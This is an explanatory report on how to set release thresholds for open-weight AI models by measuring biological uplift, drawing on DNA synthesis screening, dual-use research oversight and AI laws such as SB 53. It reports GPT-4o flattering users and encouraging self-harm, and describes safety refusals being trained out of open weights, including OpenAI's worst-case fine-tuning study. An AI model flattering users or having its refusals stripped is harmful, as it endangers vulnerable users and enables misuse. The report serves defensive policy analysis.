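# Release thresholds for open-weight AI models based on biological uplift over public sources

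## What a release threshold has to decide

Developers store a large language model as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these billions of values until the model gives useful answers. Some developers keep the file on their own servers and let customers send questions over the internet, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. Others publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough computing power can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

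A release threshold is the point at which a model counts as too dangerous to publish. The biological danger is that a model helps someone make and spread a pathogen or a toxin. Textbooks, research papers and search engines already offer such a person a good deal of help, so researchers usually describe the danger in terms of uplift, meaning how much more likely the person is to succeed with the model than without it.

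### Hosting a model and publishing its weights

A company that hosts a model processes every request on its own machines, so it can check who its customers are, scan their requests for signs of misuse, block some answers and close accounts. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported accounts, according to CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those people had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, its developer would have had no requests to scan or accounts to ban.

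A developer also cannot take back published weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published in August 2025, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month at the time of the paper. It could stop distributing the file, but existing copies would still work. This matters when a developer is unsure about a model, because it can host the model now and publish it later, but cannot return to hosting alone after publishing.

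The remaining safeguards are inside the model. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and these refusals, unlike a filter on a company's server, are included when someone downloads the model. But a user who has the weights can train the refusals away, often cheaply, and Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of open-weight text models. Attackers don't each need the skill to do it because, as Tse and colleagues note, one competent team can remove a model's refusals and republish it for ordinary users to download.

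A test of the model as released can therefore give the wrong answer. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI gave gpt-oss a set of long-form questions on biological threats. The release version scored zero because it declined to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge. The researchers then trained a private copy to comply with harmful requests and to do better at biology. That copy scored higher than human experts on the same questions, though some of the gain came from the extra biology training.

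A release threshold has to apply to the model without its refusals. The same weights might therefore be acceptable behind a company's filters but not as a download. This is a difference of degree, since users sometimes trick hosted models past their safeguards too, but only the host can respond when it notices.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Write p0 for a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the baseline alone, meaning whatever the person could use without the model. Write p1 for the chance once the model is added. Uplift then has two common forms:

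- the difference, p1 − p0
- the ratio, p1 / p0

Suppose that 5 of 100 people succeed without the model and 10 of 100 similar people succeed with it. The difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Both figures are correct, and "the model doubles the chance of success" sounds a good deal worse than "the model adds five points". With these numbers the choice is mostly one of tone. When p0 is close to zero it becomes a matter of substance, as some invented cases make plain:

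| p0 | p1 | Ratio | Difference | Added successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 2 | 40 points | 400 |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 points | 50 |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 10 | 0.009 points | 0.09 |

The last row has by far the largest ratio but adds almost no successes. If p0 is zero, the ratio is undefined, and a single success in the group with the model makes the uplift look infinite.

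Another argument for using the difference comes from how risk analysts calculate harm. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the expected yearly harm from a type of attack as N × P × h, where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm from a success. The harm that AI adds is this product with AI minus the product without it. If the model changes only the chance of success, from p0 without AI to p1 with it, the added harm is N × h × (p1 − p0). An analyst can put the difference directly into this formula, but would also need p0 to use a ratio.

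Small differences are not necessarily safe. If h is an epidemic, even 0.009 points may be too much, and N could rise if a model makes the work look feasible and more people try it. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for access through a public paid service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights, since users may copy the model and remove its safeguards. They call the factor a simplifying assumption. They decline to give a numerical threshold for biology because they find the evidence too thin to support one.

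Small base rates also make ratios hard to measure. If 1 person in 100 succeeds without the model and 2 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 2, but it depends on one extra person. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Given the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. (Odds are p / (1 − p), so when p is small, doubling the odds nearly doubles p.)

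The forecasts for that trial also show that ratios and differences can rank uplift in opposite orders, even at ordinary success rates. The trial's planners assumed success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with language models, while a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters expected 12.0% and 27.0%. The panel therefore expected slightly more uplift than the planners as a ratio (2.25 against 2.15), but much less as a difference (15 percentage points against 21.6).

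A ratio reported without its base rate can mislead. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology question sets as novices with only the internet. A rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83% would fit that ratio.

### Baseline, person and amount

A threshold stated as "no significant uplift" is incomplete, because whoever writes the rule must also specify what the person already has, who the person is and how much gain is too much. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, set all three in advance in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The person already has the internet and an ordinary search engine. For biology, the person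 has passed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject but has not finished a life sciences degree. The gain is too much if it is statistically significant, is at least 10% of the scale's range, and appears both among people who plan from scratch with the model and among people who use it to improve a plan they already have.

Each setting, including the baseline, can change the verdict. In the worked example, 5 of 100 succeed with public sources and 10 of 100 with the new model, so the model adds 5 points. If 9 of 100 would succeed with public sources plus AI models that anyone can already download, the same model adds only 1 point over that wider baseline. Wallace and colleagues made the wider comparison for gpt-oss, using open-weight models already in circulation, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2. They concluded that its marginal risk, the risk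 that a release adds to what exists without it, was minimal.

The choice of person matters because p0 varies so much with training. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% and a trained biologist's from 30% to 40%, the novice's chance rises by a larger ratio (5 against 1.3) but by fewer percentage points (4 against 10). There are also far more novices than trained biologists. Developers do not agree on whom to worry about. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) collected the wording of twelve company safety policies. Amazon's refers to a non-expert, Microsoft's refers to both medium-skilled people and experts with doctorates, and Nvidia's does not specify any kind of person.

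A company that hosts a model can partly avoid this choice by admitting only vetted biologists, but publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open-weight release, therefore recommends that a developer list each class of people affected and estimate what each could obtain with and without the release. A state laboratory may have good substitutes for the model where a lone amateur has none. This approach seems sounder, though it requires several estimates of p0, and even one is hard to obtain.

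The rule used by Gupta and colleagues limits the difference in the rated likelihood of success. On a scale from 0 to 100%, a rise from 5% to 10% would fall short of the limit, although the likelihood has doubled. The ratings are also only stand-ins for p0 and p1, because experts scored written plans that nobody carried out. Requiring statistical significance guards against false alarms, but a small or noisy study will seldom reach it, so a model can pass because the test was weak. A significance test helps a developer judge whether a gain is real, but not how large a gain is tolerable. That depends on how many people might try and how much harm one success would cause, and no uplift study measures either.

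### The dispute of 2026

For some years these questions mattered little in practice, because open-weight models were well behind the best hosted ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that put the lag at 6 to 12 months. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating one of its hosted systems, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" capability in biology, the level at which a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If that lag holds, open-weight models of similar ability should arrive around the middle of 2026. This projection is based on the lag in general ability, not on measurements of any particular model's capability in biology.

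In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and it published the weights later that month. Within a day of the presentation, K3 replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). But Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a Semafor columnist, in *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, judged it far behind them at finding security flaws. He thought the Chinese open models of the day could not yet do much damage but expected that later ones might.

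Even so, the White House was reportedly considering trade restrictions on Chinese AI laboratories in response to K3, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed*. Dozens of technology companies signed a letter against restricting open weights, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and that governments should require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. In August the administration instead planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced systems, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By November US officials had still imposed no restriction and were discussing whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, as The Straits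 Times reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

Apart from Amodei's tests, these proposals sort models by country of origin or by how they reach users, whereas a release threshold would sort them by what they enable people to do. In the same month, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. There are three competing positions on what such a threshold should be. A public-sources baseline would let a developer release any model that gives an attacker little more than textbooks, papers and internet search do. An existing-models baseline would also count the AI models already available to the attacker, and would allow a release that adds little to them. A fixed limit would forbid the release of any model with certain dangerous capabilities, regardless of what people can already obtain elsewhere.

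## How biological screening defines concern and treats public information

Companies that make DNA to order had to define biological danger long before AI developers did. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis, and by the middle of that decade private groups had written screening software that gene synthesis companies could use voluntarily, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. In 2010, US government guidance gave companies a working concern threshold, the point at which a sequence is dangerous enough to need action. Anyone can look up genetic sequences in open databases, which was a problem for the officials who set that threshold and is now a problem for developers of open-weight models.

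### How a company checks an order

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, long chains built from four kinds of chemical unit called nucleotides. A laboratory that needs a gene can order it from a company, known in the rules as a provider, by sending a text file that lists the gene's nucleotides in order. The provider makes the molecule and ships it. Some laboratories instead make nucleic acids themselves, using a machine called a benchtop synthesizer.

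A 2024 US government framework set out the checks that a provider should make, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* describes each one. For every order, the provider records the customer's name, institution, address and contact details. It also compares the ordered sequence with databases of known sequences to find any "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA or RNA that the framework treats as contributing to disease or toxicity. If it finds none, the provider can fill the order.

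If an order contains a sequence of concern, the provider has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate need for it. Staff check that the customer belongs to a genuine institution, that the institution has legal standing and a reason to use synthetic nucleic acids, and that neither shows warning signs. They also ask whether the customer will pass the material on, and if so, they check the recipient too. A vaccine laboratory could pass these checks and receive its order. If doubts remain, the provider can refuse the order and report it to the authorities, including the FBI. The provider keeps records of flagged orders, with the reasons for each decision, for at least three years.

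A flag therefore prompts an inquiry but does not by itself stop a sale. Suppose a hypothetical provider receives 100,000 orders, the sequence check flags 1,000, and one of those comes from someone who means harm. Refusing every flagged order would block 999 legitimate orders to stop one harmful one. Because the provider can question customers instead, it can use a sequence check that often flags harmless work.

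### Lists, lengths and harmless matches

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) based its 2010 guidance on two government lists of regulated organisms and toxins, called regulated agents here. The lists are the Biological Select Agents and Toxins list and, for international orders, the Commerce Control List. The guidance advised providers to look for stretches of at least 200 base pairs that were unique to regulated agents, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from the department's preparedness agency (ASPR). (A base pair is a nucleotide and its partner on the opposite strand of DNA.)

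Providers compare each stretch of an order with known sequences and treat it as a sequence of concern if the closest match belongs to a listed agent. The 2024 framework made an exception for a stretch identical to one found in an unlisted organism or toxin. Related organisms share much of their DNA, so a stretch that matches a dangerous bacterium may match a harmless relative equally well.

The framework also let providers exempt some sequences that come from listed agents. All bacteria need certain genes to live, and these genes are no more dangerous when they come from a dangerous species. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives DNA gyrase, ribosomal RNA and hexokinase as examples. A provider could exempt such a gene only if nobody could reasonably think its function contributed to disease or toxicity. It could not exempt any sequence from a listed virus, or any sequence that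 might restore the virulence of a weakened strain.

Providers screen an order in windows, which are overlapping stretches of a fixed length. An order of 1,000 nucleotides contains 801 windows of 200 nucleotides or 951 windows of 50. Three nucleotides code for one amino acid, so a 200-nucleotide window covers at most 66 whole amino acids and a 50-nucleotide window at most 16. A shorter window lets the provider recognise smaller pieces of a dangerous gene, but it holds less information about where a piece came from. More harmless orders will therefore match something on a list, and the provider will need good exemptions and more staff time for follow-up.

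### From resemblance to function

A list misses harmful sequences from unlisted organisms. In 2023 HHS therefore widened its definition to all sequences that contribute to pathogenicity (the ability to cause disease) or toxicity, whether or not they come from regulated agents. It also recommended 50-nucleotide windows and extended the advice to every type of synthetic DNA and RNA. HHS's *SynNA Guidance 2023* (2023) describes a gradual move by providers towards screening by function, as scientists verify what particular sequences do and screening methods improve.

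In April 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy made much of this advice a condition of federal funding. Anyone with US government funding for life sciences research could buy synthetic nucleic acids and benchtop synthesizers only from companies that complied with its framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Providers declared their own compliance. They could keep using the lists and 200-nucleotide windows until 13 October 2026, when they were to switch to 50-nucleotide windows and "make efforts" to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity.

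The framework offered three criteria for choosing these additional sequences: scientific evidence that the sequence contributes to disease or toxicity in humans and animals, how easily someone could misuse it, and how likely people were to recognise it as a candidate for misuse, judged by how widely its function is known. Public knowledge therefore adds to concern under the last criterion, although it favours release when AI models are judged against a public-sources baseline.

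| US rule | What counts as a sequence of concern | Length | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Sequences unique to listed agents | 200 base pairs | Voluntary |
| 2023 guidance | All sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, as soon as practical | 50 nucleotides | Voluntary |
| 2024 framework, before 13 October 2026 | Best matches to listed agents, with exemptions | 200 nucleotides | Condition of federal research funding |
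| 2024 framework, from 13 October 2026 | The same, plus efforts to cover other harmful sequences | 50 nucleotides | Condition of federal research funding |
| NSTM-6, 5 November 2026 | Set by a list and algorithm that a federal agency maintains | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more | Condition of federal research funding, with verification and penalties |

The 2024 framework rested on an executive order that the Trump administration rescinded in January 2025. A new order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed that deadline by 15 months. On 2 October 2026, Ram wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (2026) that the shift from resemblance to function was still due on 13 October, but that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised for applying it. Providers therefore had no agreed way to decide which unlisted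 sequences to flag. Even if some of them switched on time, the White House replaced the framework 23 days later.

### The national policy of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which also works on biological risks, summarises it in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*. People and institutions with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must not run any job that a verified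 screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST verifies.

NTI describes the policy's sequences of concern as stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. "Linked to" could cover both a sequence that comes from a dangerous organism and one that itself does harm, so the wording does not settle whether concern is defined by a list or by function. In practice NIST will make that choice, because it will maintain the list and algorithm that determine what counts. Under the 2024 framework, each provider chose its own software, and two compliant providers could reach different verdicts on the same order. A common list and algorithm should make such disagreements rarer, but any mistake by NIST will affect every provider at once.

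NIST will test screeners and suppliers by posing as an adversary, whereas the earlier framework relied on companies' own statements. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments to *Science* from Drew Endy of Stanford University, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also welcomed the policy but found some of its key wording vague. The government is phasing it in over 340 days, with full effect in October 2027.

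The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US purchasing conditions could still spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That depends on whether suppliers that serve both covered and private customers choose to screen all of them. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to pass a law covering the whole market.

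### Agreeing on what counts

Specialists disagree about what belongs on an agency's control list. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes an early attempt to measure how well screening tools work. A working group of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, had four tool developers screen sequences from three groups of controlled organisms, including *Orbivirus*, a genus of viruses, and *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. The group wanted a baseline of accuracy for comparing tools, but ambiguous definitions of risk made this hard, because if experts classify the same gene differently, there is no agreed answer to check the tools against.

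Work on a standard definition has therefore turned to a rubric, a set of written criteria for classifying sequences consistently, and to test sets for trying it out. For controlled viruses, disputed classifications fell by 44.3%, a useful gain that still left more than half of the disputes unresolved. People who follow the same criteria can also agree on a wrong answer, so agreement doesn't establish accuracy. But with a rubric they at least have to state what they disagree about, which might be the biology of a gene or how much evidence is enough.

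Some would go further and count only sequences with a demonstrated harmful function, partly to reduce the cost of screening. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is expensive, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue. If most of a listed bacterium's genes do no harm by themselves, a provider that flags them all has to review many harmless orders. Frequent false alarms may also make staff less attentive to real ones. A rule based on demonstrated function would tie each flag to evidence about the sequence itself, whatever organism it came from.

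Harm is difficult to demonstrate because researchers have studied only some genes closely enough to know their part in disease, and a provider cannot run experiments on an order before filling it. AI makes this harder because scientists now use it to design sequences that look less like anything in nature. As Gammack notes, most screening compares orders with known pathogens and toxins, so it becomes less reliable as designs move away from them. A new design would also have no experimental record, so a rule that required proof of harm would let it through until somebody supplied that proof.

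The 2024 framework varied the burden of proof according to a sequence's source. Every sequence from a listed virus counted as a concern unless an identical one occurred in an unlisted organism. A gene from a listed bacterium also counted, but a provider could exempt it by showing that its function was harmless. A sequence from an unlisted organism did not count by default, but it could be added for reasons that included evidence of harm. This seems better than requiring proof of harm for every sequence, since it requires the least evidence where a mistake could be worst. It still depends on the list including the right organisms.

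### Why publication does not clear an order

None of these rules lets a provider ignore a sequence of concern because it is already published. This is because a customer who sends a provider a sequence already has the information and is asking for the physical molecule. The provider would be supplying the same molecule however many other people could look up the sequence.

Publishing a sequence may even make an order for it more worrying. ASPR cites the open availability of genetic sequence data, along with advances in synthesis, as a reason for concern that someone could use biotechnology to cause harm. Keeping a sequence secret would protect the public to some degree, but once it is freely available, protection has to come from controlling the material. The framework's criterion about widely known functions follows the same reasoning, because a would-be attacker is more likely to think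 of a sequence whose effects are well known.

Under screening rules, availability elsewhere does not justify supplying material either. Gammack complains that when a provider refuses an order, a less careful competitor may fill it. The industry's larger firms have asked for legislation to bind every provider, rather than concluding that refusal is pointless and filling such orders themselves. Their position resembles an objection to the existing-models baseline for AI, because the least careful supplier would set the standard if every supplier reasoned from what its competitors sell.

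The analogy is imperfect because DNA runs out. Each customer has to place a separate order, so each refusal can still stop somebody, whereas any number of people can use a published model file. Once a model is freely downloadable, withholding another with the same ability may stop nobody. This gives the existing-models baseline a justification that a similar baseline for DNA would lack.

### Rules for publishing research

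Officials and editors consider what is already known when deciding whether to release information. In the United States, these decisions fall under oversight of dual-use research, which people could apply to harm as well as benefit. In 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, proposed a framework for deciding whether to communicate a finding. Under it, people consider, among other questions, whether the work provides novel information that someone could intentionally misuse. A journal that rejects a finding already in the literature keeps little from an attacker.

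The board faced its best-known case in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, and had sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Leaving them out could only help while they remained unpublished, and Fouchier had already described his findings at a conference.

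In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised manuscripts in March and changed its advice, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. It concluded that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowledge of the mutations might help countries watch for dangerous strains. Both papers appeared that year.

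The case shows how much a judgement about added information depends on who makes it and when. The same board reached different answers within four months, after reading revised papers and hearing more about the benefits, and even then a third of those voting opposed publishing one paper in full. The board could read two finished manuscripts, whereas someone assessing a language model has to judge how it might answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

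Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) use the H5N1 papers as one of their cases in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, a study of information that could cause harm by spreading. They recommend that scientists anticipate hazards before starting work and consider how much new information would help both well-meaning and malicious people. They also advise disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages malicious people. Their approach is close to an uplift test because it considers how much help the information adds, but it also weighs help to defenders, which p1 − p0 for an attacker leaves out.

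The US policy of July 2026 on high-risk life sciences research applies at an earlier stage, when the government decides whether to fund the work. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research* (2026), the term covers research that could have significant negative consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving outcomes such as making a biological agent more harmful or resistant to treatment. The policy moves away from lists of named pathogens, as the screening rules had begun to do. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, said one of its principles is that some research is "too risky to pursue", according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

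That principle is closer to a fixed limit than to a baseline. The definition depends on what an experiment could produce, and an experiment can produce a dangerous organism even if its method is already in textbooks. What is already public matters later, when the results exist and somebody wants to share them. US oversight of research therefore uses both approaches, at different stages of the same project.

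A newer proposal would restrict access to some of the data used to train AI models. It sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, with tighter access controls at the higher levels and most data left open. The concern is what a model could learn from a dataset, even if no human reader could do much with it. Timing matters, as it did for the H5N1 papers, because controls can keep new measurements out of public training sets but cannot retrieve data that people have already downloaded. The levels would therefore be most useful for unreleased data.

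Providers may build databases of sequences of concern for screening. Under the 2024 framework, they were to protect a database with suitable cybersecurity if it covered unregulated agents or gathered information that could pose biosecurity risks. Such a database could consist largely of published findings, but it would be dangerous because somebody had already searched the literature and collected the harmful parts in one place. For similar reasons, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which providers might let an order through.

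### What carries over to AI models

The shift from judging sequences by resemblance to judging them by function also applies well to AI models. Searching a model's training data for the names of dangerous organisms would be like matching orders against a list. It would flag a good deal of ordinary medicine and reveal little about whether the model can help someone complete a harmful task. Testing the model on such tasks, or on safe substitutes, is closer to judging a sequence by what it does. The argument about demonstrated harm also applies, since a developer who waits for proof of uplift will release some dangerous models, while one who presumes danger from a model's general knowledge of biology will withhold some useful ones.

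Under NSTM-6, a federal agency tests the screeners and maintains a common standard, so suppliers no longer verify their own screening. Governments could arrange the same independent verification for tests of AI models, but they would face the same problems with funding and deadlines.

Exemptions are harder to apply to open-weight models. A provider judges each sequence separately, so it can fill most of a customer's orders and hold back one. A developer publishes a model whole, so knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher is released along with knowledge that helps an attacker. The closest equivalent is data filtering, in which the developer leaves hazardous material out of the training data, but this has to be done before the model is trained.

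Open-weight release has no equivalent of the customer check. In the invented example above, the provider could tolerate 999 false alarms because it could question each customer. Published weights are available to everyone at once, so the release threshold has to replace both the sequence check and the customer check. Mistakes are also harder to correct. When NIST adds a sequence to its list, the change can apply to the next order, and officials must review the whole policy at least every four years. A developer who learns after release that a threshold was too high can apply the lesson only to the next model. Screening will still hinder some users of the released model from getting the material they would need, which reduces the harm a release can do, but the developer does not control that screening.

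Neither set of rules on public information fits a model neatly. Its weights are information, but the publishers' test of whether content is new would miss some of the risk. A model trained only on published text might reveal no unpublished fact and still raise a novice's chance of success by finding the relevant material, explaining it and helping when something goes wrong. In this respect it is more like the provider's database of sequences of concern, which needs protection even if every entry is public. A developer who uses a public-sources baseline therefore has to measure uplift rather than check whether the model's answers are already in print.

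## How AI laws and company frameworks define uplift

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest models to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. It excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, and New York and Illinois have adopted the same exclusion. European rules use other comparisons, and OpenAI's framework measures its models against the tools available in 2021.

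### The public-information clause

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. For biological risks, the incident must involve a model that provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon.

The Act then excludes risks from a model's output if the public can already get the same information, "in a substantially similar form", from a source other than a foundation model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act's definition of a foundation model covers general-purpose systems, such as chatbots, that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

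This is a public-sources baseline, and its last few words rule out an existing-models baseline, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. Specialised AI tools may still count as public sources. A program that only predicts protein shapes, for example, is arguably not a foundation model, because it wasn't designed for general output.

The clause covers information, which is only part of what a model offers. If a model works out why a novice's experiment failed, its developer might argue that every fact in the answer is already public. But the words "substantially similar form" suggest a narrower exclusion, since a set of published papers is not much like an explanation tailored to one experiment. On that reading, the clause exempts output that repeats a published text but not most of the help that uplift studies try to measure.

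The Act applies to frontier models, meaning those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. It does not forbid their release, but developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that describes their risk thresholds and safeguards. When they release a model, they must also summarise their assessments of its catastrophic risks.

Open-weight models get no exemption from these duties and face no extra test. The Act defines "deploy" as making a model available for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which plainly includes publishing the weights. But some duties achieve less after an open release:

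- A developer must protect unreleased weights from theft, which no longer applies once anyone can download them.
- It must report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, but it has no user requests to monitor and may learn of misuse only from the news.
- Unauthorised changes to the weights count as an incident if they lead to death or injury, but a developer that lets everyone modify its model has authorised most changes in advance.

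The legislature also acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Open-weight models have often belonged to one of these two groups.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's public-information clause and its definition of "deploy". It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and bars large developers from deploying a frontier model in the state until they have filed a disclosure statement, which mostly identifies the company and its owners. The Act applies to models that operate even partly in New York. That could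 include a foreign company's open-weight model that a New Yorker downloads and runs, although collecting a fine from the company might be difficult.

An amendment from the Illinois General Assembly uses the same clause, including the words about foundation models. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* omits those words, summarising the exclusion as covering information "already publicly accessible in substantially similar form". Someone who relied on the summary could conclude that an answer from any downloadable chatbot is exempt, but the full clause rules this out.

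These laws also give legal force to thresholds that companies set themselves. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The developer can still change its framework, and so could lawfully raise its biological threshold, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

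### The European comparison with safe models

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can show that they are doing so. A company that signs the code divides each major risk into measurable tiers, based on what a model can do. It decides which tiers are acceptable and adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests and safeguards that people get around. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

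The code's rules for accepting risk have no exclusion for public information. Each company chooses where to set its capability tiers and may also take estimates of risk into account. The code therefore requires a threshold without specifying a baseline. One company could measure its model against textbooks and another against rival models, as long as each justified its choice.

Existing models do matter in two parts of the code. The first is a lighter procedure for a "similarly safe or safer model", which a company compares with a "safe reference model". The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the reference model must already have been shown to comply with the code. The comparison considers benchmark scores and features such as architecture. A company that shows its model qualifies does not have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or publish a summary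 of its report on the model, but it must still justify the comparison to the EU's AI Office.

If a model that gives novices serious help with a pathogen is already in circulation, a developer could cite it under an existing-models baseline as a reason to release another model like it. The European procedure would not allow it as a reference, because nobody has shown that its risks are acceptable. Open-weight models whose risks have been accepted may be especially useful as references, since a company usually lacks the necessary technical details of its rivals' closed models.

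The code does use existing models as a baseline for protection against theft. Signatories need not follow its security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This makes sense to the extent that a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the exemption refers to capabilities in general, and a model could be weaker overall but better at biology.

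Several of the code's other provisions suit open weights fairly well. The glossary in the online edition, *AI Act Documents*, defines a model to include its versions with few or no safeguards, so a company cannot assess only the version with full safeguards. Safeguards must withstand attempts to remove them through further training, and the code's suggested ways to reduce risk include withholding the weights at first. The code also lists withdrawing or recalling a model as a possible remedy, but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

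### Thresholds in company frameworks

Many developers published frontier safety policies after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Zhang describes these policies as if-then commitments. If tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, the company applies safeguards it chose in advance. These might restrict the model to verified users or, for a higher threshold, keep it from the public altogether.

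OpenAI has the most explicit baseline. Its biological threshold is the "High" level, which a model reaches if it offers novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI compares this assistance with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021", as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. This wording comes from the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI still used the High level in July 2026, when its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) assigned it to all three GPT-5.6 models.

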